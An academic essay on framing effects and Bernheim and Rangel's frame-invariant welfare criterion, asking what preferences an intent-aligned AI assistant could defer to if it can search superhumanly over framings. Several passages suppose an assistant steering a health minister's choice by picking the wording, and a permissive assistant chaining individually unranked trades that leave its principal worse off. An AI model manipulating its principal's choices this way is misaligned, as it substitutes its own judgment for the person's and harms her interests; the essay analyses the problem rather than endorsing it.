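# Superhuman search over framings and what remains of frame-invariant preferences

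## The problem of deferring to someone whose answer depends on the wording

A person's choice between two options can depend on how they are described, even when both descriptions fit the same options. Psychologists call this a framing effect. It is a problem for any helper that must find out what a person wants and act on it, because the person may want opposite things under different wordings of the same question. A cautious helper might rely only on preferences that hold under every wording. But a machine that can generate and test enormous numbers of framings might find, for almost any preference, one that reverses it, leaving the helper almost nothing to rely on.

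A *frame* is a feature of how a choice is presented that can change what a person chooses without changing the options. Economists also call it an ancillary condition. Wording is the usual example, but others include the order of the options, a preselected default, and an arbitrary number mentioned just beforehand. A *reversal* is a pair of frames under which the same person chooses differently from the same options.

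### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 students read descriptions that stated how many people would be saved. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A and 28 percent chose B.

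A second group, of 155 people, read the options described by how many people would die. Under program C, 400 people would die. Program D carried a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 people would. If 200 people out of 600 survive, then 400 die, so C is A reworded, and D is B reworded. But 22 percent chose C and 78 percent chose D.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. If $v$ is the value a person puts on an outcome, and we ignore the theory's separate treatment of probabilities, then among gains $v(200) > \tfrac{1}{3}v(600)$, so the sure program looks better. Among losses, $v(-400) < \tfrac{2}{3}v(-600)$, so the sure program looks worse. The wording changes the preference by changing the reference point, so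 anyone who knows the pattern can guess which wording will favor which program.

The effect has replicated well. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, estimates its size at about *d* = 0.60, a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations between the two groups. He also cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63 percent took the sure option when it was worded as a gain and 41 percent when it was worded as a loss. That 22-point gap is smaller than the 50-point gap in the original study. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reports on a project that retested 13 psychological effects on 36 samples totaling 6,344 people, and the disease problem was among the ten that replicated.

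The two wordings may not describe the same options. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean *at least* 200. DeKay (2026) tested this in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, with 1,697 American adults and four scenarios built like the disease problem. With the usual incomplete descriptions, people took the gamble in 23.8 percent of choices under the gain wording and 47.5 percent under the loss wording. When DeKay spelled out both the good and the bad side of every option, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 percent. So incompleteness accounts for a good part of the effect, but apparently not all of it.

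DeKay also warns against assuming that results from comparisons between groups hold for individuals. A reversal happens within one person, but in the 1981 study different people read the two versions, so the percentages don't show who would have switched. Still, if the two groups were alike and each respondent had a settled answer to each version, the fall from 72 to 22 percent means that at least half of the respondents would have chosen the sure program in the first version and rejected it in the second.

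Tversky and Kahneman compare discovering such a reversal to noticing that which of two mountains looks taller changes as one walks around them. Some of those impressions must be wrong, because the mountains have a true height, but Tversky and Kahneman point out that preferences have no such objective standard. On their account, people would like their preferences not to depend on the frame, are normally unaware of the other frames, and often do not know how to resolve the conflict once they see it.

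### An assistant that has to ask

Suppose the person choosing is a health minister, and an AI assistant must carry out whichever program she wants. AI safety researchers call such an assistant *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its principal, the person it acts for, wants. An intent-aligned assistant can be ignorant, clumsy, or wrong about what the minister currently wants, as long as it is trying to get that right. Trying includes asking her when it is unsure and the matter is worth her time.

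Asking the minister what she wants doesn't resolve the assistant's uncertainty, as it normally would, when her answer depends on the wording, and being able to predict her answer makes the assistant's position worse. Suppose it can predict that she will choose the sure program if it talks about survivors and the gamble if it talks about deaths. It has to use some wording, and whichever it uses, it knows her answer before it asks and knows that different words would have produced the opposite answer. A less capable assistant that picked a wording without knowing its effect would have influenced her just as much, but it would not have been choosing her answer for her.

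The obvious ways around this problem don't get very far. If the assistant flips a coin between the two wordings, chance determines the answer. If it works from the minister's past choices instead of asking her, it relies on choices she also made under some frame. Giving her both wordings at once has some support. Kühberger describes an experiment in which the framing effect disappeared once the sure option mentioned both the 200 saved and the 400 dead. But a two-sided description is also a frame, with its own predictable answer, and it can be worded in more than one way. People answered DeKay's complete descriptions differently depending on whether they contrasted "saved" with "not saved" or "die" with "do not die".

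*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues more broadly that most systems trained and deployed among humans will affect human preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. The paper treats avoiding unwanted influence as harder than steering people toward a chosen outcome. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also starts from the claim that influence is inevitable, and recasts alignment as the problem of measuring and governing it. Both works are mostly about preferences that change through contact with AI systems, but the minister's case requires only one question from an assistant that can foresee her reaction to the wording. Researchers have already trained machines to steer people's choices in experiments.

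### Counting only what every frame agrees on

If no wording has a good claim to be neutral, the assistant might consult all of them. A frame is *admissible* if the choices it leads to count as evidence of what the person prefers. Under the *unanimity rule*, option A ranks above option B only if no admissible frame leads the person to choose B when both are available. A ranking that passes this test is an *invariant ranking*.

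If the rule admits both wordings of the disease problem, it ranks neither the sure program nor the gamble above the other, because the minister switches between them. Suppose there were also a third program that would save only 50 people for certain. If she preferred the sure 200 to it under both wordings, the assistant would have an invariant ranking of those two programs and could act on it. If a colleague of hers chose the sure 200 over the gamble under both wordings, the colleague's answers would give the assistant an invariant ranking on the original question too.

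The rule comes from welfare economics. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a formal version for a planner who has to judge whether a policy makes someone better off when that person's choices conflict. They advised the planner to respect choices where they give clear guidance and accept the ambiguity elsewhere. This would appeal to the designer of an intent-aligned assistant because the assistant no longer has to determine the answer by picking a frame. But the rule sometimes gives no answer, and then the assistant needs some other basis for acting or for leaving things alone.

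How much is lost depends on how often frames conflict. Bernheim and Rangel's central premise was that people's choices are fairly coherent underneath the anomalies. But they wrote that if the domain included every conceivable choice situation, inconsistency might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide", and the analyst would have to remove situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. This is a remote worry for a planner working with a handful of known framing effects, but less so for a system that can constantly write new framings and predict the response to each.

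### The objection

Spelled out, the objection has two halves. The first runs:

1. The assistant defers only to invariant rankings, the ones that no admissible frame reverses.
2. Admitting another frame can remove an invariant ranking but can never add one.
3. For almost any ranking of two options, a superhuman search over framings would find a frame that reverses it.
4. Every frame that the search finds is admissible.
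5. So almost no invariant rankings remain, and the assistant has almost nothing to defer to.

The outcome in line 5 is called *collapse* below.

Premise 1 describes the rule, but adopting it is a normative choice. No fact about people requires an assistant to insist on agreement among all frames rather than some weaker form of agreement.

Premise 2 is a matter of logic. A ranking has to hold under every admissible frame, so one that holds under a thousand frames also holds under the first 999. Adding the thousandth frame can rule out a ranking, but it cannot restore one that an earlier frame ruled out.

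Premise 3 is a very strong empirical claim. The two programs in the disease problem have the same expected number of survivors, so it is perhaps not surprising that wording can change which one people choose. But Premise 3 also covers options that a person has firm views about. It is restricted to changes in framing. A message that gives the minister new facts about the programs does not count, because Bernheim and Rangel define the available options relative to the information she has.

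Premise 3 might still be true because of the number of frames a search could cover. If each new frame had one chance in a hundred of reversing a given ranking, independently of all the others, the ranking would survive a hundred frames about 37 percent of the time and a thousand frames about once in 23,000. Assuming independence favors the premise, since someone whose answer stays the same across fifty versions of a question will probably give the same answer to the fifty-first. But a system could improve on random search by keeping whatever moved the minister slightly and building on it. It could also do this without showing her any of the frames, because the rule depends on what she *would* choose under each admissible frame, and an accurate enough prediction of that does as well as a trial.

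Premise 4 is normative. It concerns which of a person's answers deserve to count as evidence of what she prefers, and no experiment on framing effects could settle that alone. It is also the natural premise to give up. If the search turns up a paragraph so convoluted that the minister picks the wrong program by mistake, why should her mistake cancel a preference she expresses everywhere else? Removing frames from the admissible set for reasons like this is called *pruning*, and the second half of the objection is about who does it:

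6. To prevent collapse, someone has to prune the admissible frames, and pruning requires a judgment about which frames are reasonable.
7. The assistant may be the one that makes this judgment.
8. In that case the assistant's own judgment helps to determine what the principal counts as preferring, and deference was supposed to keep that judgment out.

Discarding some framings seems harmless. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, respondents made two choices between gambles side by side, and 73 percent chose a pair that together gave a 25 percent chance of winning \$240 and a 75 percent chance of losing \$760. Another available pair gave the same chances of winning \$250 and losing \$750. When a new group saw the gambles already combined, everyone chose the better pair, so discarding the first presentation doesn't seem to impose anything on anyone.

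In the disease problem, by contrast, an assistant has a reasonable-sounding ground for excluding either wording. It could exclude the wording about deaths because it is alarming and conclude that the minister prefers the sure program, or exclude the wording about survivors because it leaves out the 400 deaths and conclude that she prefers the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman thought it was not obvious which preference a person should abandon here.

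Premise 6 is therefore only partly a matter of logic. The first three premises imply that someone must exclude some frames if the rule is to keep much content, but which frames to exclude is a normative question. Premise 7 is empirical because it depends on how people build and govern the assistant. A developer or a legislature could fix the list of admissible frames in advance, though the assistant would still have to apply it to framings that nobody had anticipated. The minister could write the list herself, but her view of which frames are reasonable may depend on how the assistant words that question.

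## Bernheim and Rangel's rule: count only choices that no frame reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2009) defined welfare directly in terms of a person's choices. When those choices conflict, many economists try to infer her "true" preferences. Bernheim and Rangel wanted to avoid this because the choices alone often fit several different accounts of what she wants.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gave several reasons for granting choices this authority. One is that if someone consistently picks one option over another, and nobody can get him to switch without misleading, confusing or coercing him, we can safely conclude that he is better off with the option he picks. A superhuman search over framings would test that condition much more rigorously than any economist could.

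### From choices to a ranking

In this framework, a *choice situation* $(X, d)$ consists of the set $X$ of options open to a person, given the information she has, and a frame $d$. Her *choice correspondence* $C$ gives the set $C(X, d)$ of options in $X$ that she is willing to choose under frame $d$. This set usually contains one option, but it contains several if she would be content with any of them. For the health minister, $X$ stays the same, but $C$ gives the sure program when the assistant talks about survivors and the gamble when it talks about deaths.

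The analyst then decides which choice situations count, and these form the admissible domain $G$. Strictly speaking, $G$ contains situations rather than frames, so an analyst could admit a frame when there are two options and exclude it when there are thirty. Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite set of options appears in $G$ with at least one frame, and that the person always chooses something. (Taking nothing can be one of the options.)

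The unambiguous choice relation, $P^*$, is then:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

This is the unanimity rule in symbols. She never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, but she doesn't have to choose $x$, since she may prefer a third option to both.

The definition also covers every menu that contains $x$ and $y$, however long. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a shopper who chooses strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, whatever that flavor is, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The rule ranks neither strawberry jam nor buying nothing above the other, even though the wording hasn't changed. So a system looking for ways to break a ranking could add options to the menu as well as reword the question.

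### Why the ranking never runs in a circle

A ranking that put $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$ would be useless to a helper. Whichever of the three the person had, another would count as an improvement, so someone could keep charging her a small fee for each swap forever.

$P^*$ cannot rank options in a circle. Suppose it did, and the person had to choose from exactly those options. For each option, $P^*$ would rank another on the menu above it, so by definition she would choose none of them. This contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something. So every finite menu contains at least one option that no other available option improves on.

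$P^*$ can still have gaps in odd places. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, someone picks $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$ when she sees them in pairs, and picks $a$ when she sees all three. $P^*$ ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, but it does not rank $a$ and $c$, because she has chosen each of them when the other was available. If the analyst excludes the three-way choice from $G$, $P^*$ ranks $c$ above $a$ and becomes circular. The proof above needed her choice from the full menu, so an analyst who narrows the domain carelessly can make the ranking circular.

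### The most a ranking can contain without overruling a choice

Theorem 2 in Bernheim and Rangel's paper justifies requiring complete unanimity, even though a preference that holds under 99 percent of frames looks like fairly good evidence. A ranking *overrules* a choice if it puts $x$ above $y$ even though the person chose $y$ in some admissible situation where $x$ was available. $P^*$ never overrules a choice, and by Theorem 2 it is the most discerning ranking with that property.

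To prove this, suppose a rival ranking puts $x$ above $y$ and $P^*$ does not. Then she chose $y$ in some admissible situation where $x$ was available, and the rival overrules that choice. So a rival that never overrules a choice puts $x$ above $y$ only when $P^*$ does too. In a later restatement of the theory, Bernheim instead derived $P^*$ by setting out a few simple properties that a welfare criterion ought to have and observing that only this relation has them.

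$P^*$ can be the "most discerning" ranking and still not distinguish between any options. The null ranking, which puts no option above any other, also never overrules a choice, because it never ranks anything above what the person chose. $P^*$ improves on the null ranking if some pair of options has no reversing situation in $G$. If every pair has one, $P^*$ is the null ranking, and Theorem 2 still holds.

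Collapse would not contradict the framework, which is meant only to extract whatever agreement exists among a person's choices. Once the analyst has decided which situations are admissible, no other formula can recover the lost rankings and still respect every choice. A designer who wants more guidance has to exclude some situations or overrule some of the person's choices.

Even if $P^*$ ranked nothing, the framework would not require the assistant to stop steering. An option is a *weak welfare optimum* if nothing else available ranks above it. Anything the person chooses in an admissible situation therefore qualifies, and if $P^*$ ranks nothing, every option does. An assistant that steered the minister to the gamble by talking about deaths would have left her with an optimum. The framework also gives no ground for calling the steering itself harmful. Bernheim and Rangel derive a range for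 how much money would compensate someone for a change in circumstances, and that range always includes zero when only the frame changes. So the rule constrains which options the assistant may treat as better, but it does not help it decide which admissible wording to use.

### One "self" for each frame

Theorem 3 offers a more intuitive way to think about $P^*$. Imagine that each frame brings out a different self, and that each self has stable preferences of its own, represented by a utility function $u_d$. Then

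$$x\,P^*\,y \iff u_d(x) > u_d(y) \text{ for every admissible } d$$

In other words, $x$ ranks above $y$ if and only if every self prefers $x$ to $y$. Economists apply the same standard, the Pareto criterion, to groups of people. The theorem is about patterns of choice, whatever produces them, and Bernheim and Rangel do not claim that anyone's brain contains several decision-makers.

The equivalence needs two conditions. First, within any one frame, the person's choices must be consistent enough to fit a utility function. The jam shopper violates this condition, because no utility function makes strawberry jam better than nothing on a short menu and worse than nothing on a long one. Second, the domain must be *rectangular*, meaning that every admissible frame can accompany every admissible set of options. An arbitrary number at the top of the page can accompany any menu, but a paragraph that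 dwells on the certainty of the sure program makes no sense on a menu that doesn't include it. So if a machine tailors its framings to the options, the committee of selves is only a loose guide, and one has to use the definition of $P^*$ directly.

### What one more frame can do

Enlarging $G$ can remove rankings from $P^*$ but never add any, because the larger domain still contains every situation in the smaller one. This is Premise 2 of the objection, and it covers longer menus as well as new frames. Asking the minister which wording she would rather answer does not avoid this, because her reply is one more choice. Asking her can help only if the analyst also excludes the wording she rejected.

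This result is specific to $P^*$. Bernheim and Rangel also define a looser relation, on which $x$ beats $y$ if she sometimes chooses $x$ without $y$ but never $y$ without $x$. If she was happy with either option under all the old frames, a new frame under which she chooses only $x$ makes $x$ beat $y$ on this relation. But the looser relation can contain cycles, so it is a poor replacement for $P^*$.

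Losing a ranking can also correct a mistake. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) cites a 2012 result by Masatlioglu and colleagues, who modeled a person with limited attention and found that an analyst using Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would infer her preferences incorrectly. Suppose one program always appears at the bottom of the minister's list and she never reads that far. Because she never chooses it, the rule ranks it below the programs she reads about and chooses. A frame that moved it to the top might show that those rankings came only from the layout. This gives an assistant a reason to use more frames than the handful it starts with, even though each added frame can only remove rankings.

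In the earlier calculation, each frame had an independent 1 percent chance of reversing a ranking, and almost no rankings survived a thousand frames. This suggests that a long enough search would eliminate nearly all frame-invariant preferences.

That calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that 80 percent of the minister's rankings can't be reversed by any frame, and that each frame has a 5 percent chance of reversing any one of the others. The average chance that a frame reverses a ranking is still 1 percent. But after a thousand frames the vulnerable 20 percent are gone, while the rest will remain even after a million. We can therefore learn very little from the average rate of reversal about how the search ends, because a ranking's survival depends on whether any frame exists that can reverse it.

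Even a very rare one would matter. If only one frame in a billion would make the minister reverse some ranking, a random sample of a thousand would almost certainly miss it. But $P^*$ depends on what she would choose in *every* admissible situation, including those nobody has tried, so if that frame is admissible, the ranking was never invariant. Strictly, then, a search shows that some apparently invariant rankings were not invariant, rather than destroying invariant ones.

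An economist in 2009 had little reason to care about that distinction, since the framework ties the domain to the analyst's theory of behavior. An analyst with a theory about anchors only has to consider situations with anchors. A system that could predict the minister's response to any text would amount to a theory covering almost every situation. Bernheim and Rangel warned that choice might become useless as a guide at that scope, though they did not try to prove that the inconsistencies would reach every pair of options.

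### An example in which the frame is a number

Bernheim and Rangel apply the rule to a pattern that Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) called coherent arbitrariness. Drawing a person's attention to some number, called an anchor, changes what she chooses, but her choices are consistent with each other as long as the anchor stays fixed. In the model, she divides her income between two goods, in amounts $y$ and $z$, to maximize $u(y) + d\,v(z)$. The anchor determines $d$, and a higher $d$ means she puts more weight on the second good.

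To get numbers out of this, let both $u$ and $v$ be logarithms, so that she maximizes $\ln y + d \ln z$, and give her an income of 100 with both prices at 1. At the best split, moving a little money from one good to the other gains her nothing, which requires $1/y = d/z$. Combining this with $y + z = 100$ gives

$$z = \frac{100\,d}{1+d}$$

The wider the range of anchors, the wider the range of splits that she might choose:

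| Values of $d$ that anchors can produce | Amount of the second good she might choose | What a little more of it is worth per unit, in units of the first good, if she has 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 47 to 52 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 33 to 67 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 0.01 to 100 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 to 100 |

Every split within a range is an optimum, because some anchor leads her to choose it, and the rule ranks none of them above another. The last column has the same form as Bernheim's example of how to live with ambiguity. If someone will accept anything from \$3 to \$5 for an object, depending on the frame, he concludes that owning it is worth at least \$3 to her and no more than \$5. Those bounds are useful to anyone who can buy the object for her at \$2, but the equivalent bounds in the bottom row of the table give almost no guidance.

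Rankings that involve a trade-off disappear as the range widens. She prefers a bundle of 40 units of the first good and 90 of the second to a bundle of 50 of each whenever $d$ is above about 0.38. With anchors between 0.5 and 2, this ranking is invariant, and an assistant could act on it. Once some anchor can push $d$ below 0.38, the ranking is no longer invariant. There is such a threshold for any two bundles where one has more of the first good and the other has more of the second, so if anchors could produce every positive $d$, the rule would rank no such pair.

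The ranking then reduces to *dominance*, so one bundle still ranks above another if it has more of both goods. For example, a bundle with 51 of each good beats a bundle with 50 of each at every positive $d$. An assistant with only dominance to go on could tell the minister to reject a program that saves fewer lives and costs more, but it could not weigh lives against money for her.

### Frames that would remove dominance too

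To go further, the search would need a frame under which the person picks a bundle even though another has more of both goods. No anchor in the model can do this, because $d$ is always positive and she always prefers more of either good. A different frame might turn her against one of the goods, which would make $d$ negative. At $d = -1$, a bundle of 50 and 50 scores 0 and a bundle of 51 and 60 scores about −0.16, so she picks the smaller bundle.

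A frame might also hide the fact that one option is better, as the side-by-side presentation of Tversky and Kahneman's gambles did.

Bernheim describes how offering options in stages can leave a person with a dominated option, even when nothing is hidden from her. The following numbers illustrate his argument. Suppose a person always gives later payments half the weight of a payment today, and knows this about herself. Plan A pays her 2 this year, 2 next year and 12 the year after. Plan B pays 1, 1 and 11. A pays more every year, and she takes it when choosing directly between the two.

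Now plan A comes with an option next year to swap the remaining 2 and 12 for a single payment of 9 on the spot. She can foresee that she will accept, because next year the 9 will be worth more to her than $2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(12) = 8$. Taking A therefore means getting 2, 9 and 0, which today is worth $2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(9) = 6.5$ to her. Plan B is worth $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 11) = 7$, so she takes B, although she could have had A's original payments by taking A and refusing the swap. If this staged offer is admissible, the rule no longer ranks A above B.

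In this example she understands everything, including what the plans pay. Bernheim comments that anyone uncomfortable with the result is implicitly judging that the staged offer should not count.

Bernheim and Rangel note that in one version of this setting, where consumption can be unlimited and utility has no upper or lower bound (as with the logarithm), no plan with positive consumption throughout ranks above any other. A staged offer can attach to any plan a later temptation that the person knows she will accept and that looks arbitrarily bad from today. She will then avoid the plan to avoid the temptation, whatever the alternative is. Bernheim and Rangel regard this result as more a mathematical artifact than a plausible feature of human behavior, and they rule it out by assuming that utility has a lower bound. Still, the result shows that the definition of $P^*$ does not guarantee that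 dominance will survive.

### Small anomalies and large ones

Bernheim and Rangel also show that as a person's choices get closer to those of someone who maximizes an ordinary utility function $u$, $P^*$ gets closer to the ranking that $u$ gives. For any option $x_0$ and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, once the anomalies are small enough, $P^*$ ranks every option with utility of at least $u(x_0) + \varepsilon$ above $x_0$ and every option with utility of at most $u(x_0) - \varepsilon$ below it, so only near-ties remain unranked. In the top row of the table, for example, where $d$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, the rule narrows her best choice to a band about five units wide.

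They take this to justify the common view that a little inconsistency does little damage to standard welfare economics, and to suggest that their criterion will be reasonably discerning if the anomalies are not too large. The objection depends heavily on how the theorem measures the size of anomalies. The theorem requires that in *every* admissible situation, whatever the person chooses must be close to something the utility maximizer would choose, so it limits the largest anomaly in the domain. A person whose answers barely move under 999,999 frames but swing wildly under one more does not meet this condition, even though her average anomaly is tiny.

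Experiments on framing usually report the average effects of a few frames that a researcher thought of. A superhuman search would look for the largest effect any frame could have. Bernheim and Rangel grant that when conflicts among choices are severe enough, the ranking may be extremely coarse and the set of optima extremely large. We cannot learn from their theorems how severe the worst conflict is for any actual person. The anchoring model also gives no reason to think it likely that a real anchor could push $d$ as low as 0.01 or as high as 100.

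## How much guidance survives: Mandler's theorem and two sets of choice data

The unanimity rule can lose much of its practical value even if no frame ever produces a severe conflict. Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, applied this kind of rule to people who share a stock of goods. A division of the goods is *Pareto optimal* if no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mandler reported that a small amount of disagreement between each person's frames can make *every* division Pareto optimal. A policymaker who relies on this standard then has no reason to choose one division over another.

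Mandler studies an exchange economy, which has several people and a fixed stock of goods but no production. Each person has one set of preferences for each frame. To judge whether a new bundle of goods is better for a person, Mandler uses Bernheim and Rangel's looser relation, which allows ties under some frames, instead of $P^*$. He chose it because it recognizes more improvements than $P^*$ does, and he wanted to show that improvements are scarce even on a generous definition.

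### How a little disagreement can rule out every trade

Suppose Ann and Ben share some wood and some rice. Ann always values a unit of wood at 1 unit of rice, and Ben always values it at 1.02. As long as Ann has wood and Ben has rice, they both gain if he gives her 1.01 units of rice for each unit of wood. So the Pareto optimal divisions are those in which Ann has no wood or Ben has no rice.

If frames move each of these values by about 5 percent, Ann values wood at anything from 0.95 to 1.05 and Ben at anything from 0.97 to 1.07. Ann gains from selling wood under every frame only if she gets at least 1.05, but Ben gains from buying it under every frame only if he pays at most 0.97. The reverse trade fails too, because Ann would pay at most 0.95 and Ben would want at least 1.07. These limits don't depend on how much wood or rice either of them has, so every division is Pareto optimal.

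Small distortions also stop justifying intervention when preferences depend on frames. Suppose the smoke from each unit of wood Ben burns costs Ann 0.03 units of rice. If their preferences didn't depend on frames, Ann would now pay up to 1.03 to get a unit of wood back, and Ben would accept 1.02, so leaving the wood with him would no longer be optimal. When their preferences do depend on frames, the most Ann would pay under every frame is 0.98, and the least Ben would accept under every frame is still 1.07. The smoke therefore gives the policymaker no reason to act. Mandler draws the same conclusion about small distortions in general.

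### Supporting prices

Supporting prices explain this. A price *supports* a person's bundle if everything she ranks at least as high costs at least as much at that price. When someone maximizes one smooth utility function, each bundle has only one supporting price, but every price from 0.95 to 1.05 supports Ann's bundle. On a graph, the set of bundles she ranks above her current one has a boundary with a kink at that bundle, where an ordinary indifference curve would be smooth.

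Mandler's 2008 draft of the paper finds such ranges in several familiar kinds of behavior. Someone may refuse to pay more than a low price for slightly cleaner air but demand a much higher price to accept slightly dirtier air. Every price between the two then supports her current position. Anchoring has a similar effect, as does a tendency to keep what one has unless the alternative is better by some margin.

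The draft then proves that a typical Pareto optimum has other optima on every side, even without assuming constant values like Ann and Ben's. At any Pareto optimum, at least one price supports everyone's bundle, and usually that price lies strictly inside everyone's range. If we move a few goods from one person to another, the ranges shift slightly, but the same price still lies inside all of them. The new division is therefore Pareto optimal too, because any improvement on it would cost more at that price than all the goods that exist. The exceptions are optima where the ranges only just touch, and in nearly all the economies that Mandler considers, they take up no volume.

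The proof assumes that if two bundles are each at least as good as a third, a mixture of them is too; that people can always be made better off; and that the ranges change smoothly from one bundle to the next. The frames must also shift preferences in enough different directions, which in the anchoring example requires at least as many frames as goods. That could be a limit for a researcher with two wordings and twenty goods, but a system that writes new frames would have little trouble producing enough.

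With two people and two goods, the optima form a curve inside the set of all divisions when preferences are ordinary, but a two-dimensional region under Mandler's assumptions. For $I$ people and $L$ goods, the set of optima has $I - 1$ dimensions in the ordinary case and $L(I-1)$ in Mandler's, which is as many as the set of all divisions has.

An area can still be small. We can calculate how small in the anchoring model from the previous section, where a person maximizes $\ln y + d \ln z$ and the anchor sets $d$. Suppose Ann and Ben divide 100 units of each good and face the same range of anchors. An extra unit of the second good is worth $d\,y/z$ units of the first, so a division is optimal when Ann's range of values for $d\,y/z$ overlaps Ben's.

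| Values of $d$ that anchors can produce | Share of all divisions that are Pareto optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 only | 0% (a line) |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 7% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 43% |
| 0.01 to 100 | 99.8% |

In this model, a small disagreement between frames leaves the policymaker able to improve on 93 percent of divisions. With wood and rice, a small disagreement left the policymaker unable to improve on any division, because Ann and Ben valued the goods almost identically and neither person's valuation changed with how much they had. The amount of guidance lost to a small disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much people's trade-offs differ to begin with.

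### One principal instead of many

The theorem is trivial for a single person who owns everything, since there is only one possible division. Individual rankings need not collapse either. Ann still ranks any two bundles of wood and rice unless moving between them amounts to a trade at a price between 0.95 and 1.05. But the joint ranking disappears, because a trade has to satisfy all of Ann's frames and all of Ben's. Mandler compares this to adding people to the society, one for each frame.

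The kink does carry over to one person. Suppose Ann can trade wood for rice at a market price of 1. At that price, neither buying nor selling wood ranks above keeping what she has, however much of each she holds, so an assistant that manages her stores has no reason to trade. If the price of wood fell to 0.9, the assistant could confidently buy some. So for a single principal, mild disagreement between frames removes guidance only about close decisions, such as the minister's choice between the two disease programs.

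The full theorem applies to an assistant that serves many people. Adding people can help when the assistant is arranging trades, because anyone whose range doesn't overlap Ann's can make a trade with her that both rank as an improvement. But if the assistant is choosing a policy that affects everyone, like the minister's programs, each new person only adds frames that can block a ranking.

### Doing nothing or doing anything

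An assistant with an empty ranking still needs a policy for unranked options. A cautious assistant, which acts only on ranked improvements, would never act. In the wood and rice example, it would leave any division as it found it, however lopsided. A permissive assistant, which avoids only options that rank below the current situation, may do anything. It could take all of Ann's wood and give it to Ben, because Ben's gain keeps the new division from ranking below the old one.

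The cautious policy can be less safe than it sounds because it strongly favors the status quo. Suppose the minister prefers each disease program to no program under every frame the assistant has considered. A cautious assistant can then launch either one, though its rule doesn't determine which. If it later finds, for each program, an admissible frame under which she would rather do nothing, it has to let the disease run its course. A permissive assistant could still launch a program, but it could also decide not to.

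The permissive policy has a different flaw, which appears when an assistant makes several decisions in a row. It could trade a unit of Ann's wood for 0.96 units of rice, which is neither better nor worse for her under the rule. It could then trade that rice for 0.92 units of wood, at 1.04 units of rice per unit of wood, and the rule doesn't rank this trade either. Ann now has the same amount of rice and less wood than before, which is worse under every frame. Over a hundred rounds, she would lose almost eight units of wood.

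Sticking with the status quo prevents such losses. In a later book, Mandler argues that status quo bias protects people with incomplete preferences and is rational rather than a failure of rationality. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, likewise explains status quo bias and putting off a choice as responses to options that a person can't compare. A permissive assistant could get similar protection by remembering what Ann used to have and refusing any trade that left her with something ranked below it. But if the search has found frames that reverse even her preference for more wood over less, this protection fails because the ranking is empty and no trade can leave her with something ranked lower.

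Mandler's own remedy is to drop the requirement that nobody lose. In *Distributive Justice for Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Mandler (2020) argues that utilitarian methods, which add up gains and losses across people, can identify one best division even when individual preferences have gaps. The policymaker doesn't have to supply the comparisons that people can't make for themselves. The anchoring model illustrates how this could work. If a policymaker gives Ann's and Ben's utilities equal weight and the same anchor applies to both, the total is highest when each has half of everything, whatever the anchor is.

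In that example, the remedy settles how much Ann gets relative to Ben, but not whether Ann should have more wood or more rice, because with only one person there is no other utility to add. An assistant with a single principal would have to compare the strength of the principal's preferences across frames, which Mandler also mentions as a possible remedy.

### What students and shoppers left to go on

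In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2021) examined how much real choices conflict by applying $P^*$ to laboratory and grocery-shopping data. They counted every recorded choice as admissible.

The laboratory data came from an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti, in which 102 Italian students chose how to receive €48 in installments over nine months. For example, one plan paid €16 after three months and €32 after nine, and another paid the same amounts in reverse order. The experiment had two sets of four plans, and each student chose from every possible menu within each set, for 22 choices in all.

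The grocery data covered 1,193 Americans who lived alone and scanned their purchases for a market research company for ten years. Bouacida and Martin combined each person's food purchases for a month into a basket of six categories, such as dairy products and frozen food. For each month, they treated the basket as a choice from all the baskets that the person bought during the ten years and could have afforded that month.

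They then looked for cycles in the preferences these choices revealed. The shortest kind is a *direct reversal*, in which someone chooses $x$ when $y$ is available and, on another occasion, $y$ when $x$ is available. The rows between the table's first and last cover only people with at least one cycle, and the last row covers simulated people who choose at random.

| | Students | Households |
|---|---|---|
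| Share with at least one cycle | 53% | 100% |
| Pairs of options that $P^*$ ranks | 80% | 99.2% |
| Average number of options left per menu | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Selten's index | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Highest possible value of the index | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Selten's index for random choices | 0.22 | 0.94 |

The "options left" are those for which $P^*$ ranks no other option on the menu higher. The students' menus had about two and a half options on average, so 1.32 is close to a single recommendation. An assistant that followed the rule could usually determine what to pick, even for people whose choices were inconsistent. Bouacida and Martin had expected the guidance to be much vaguer.

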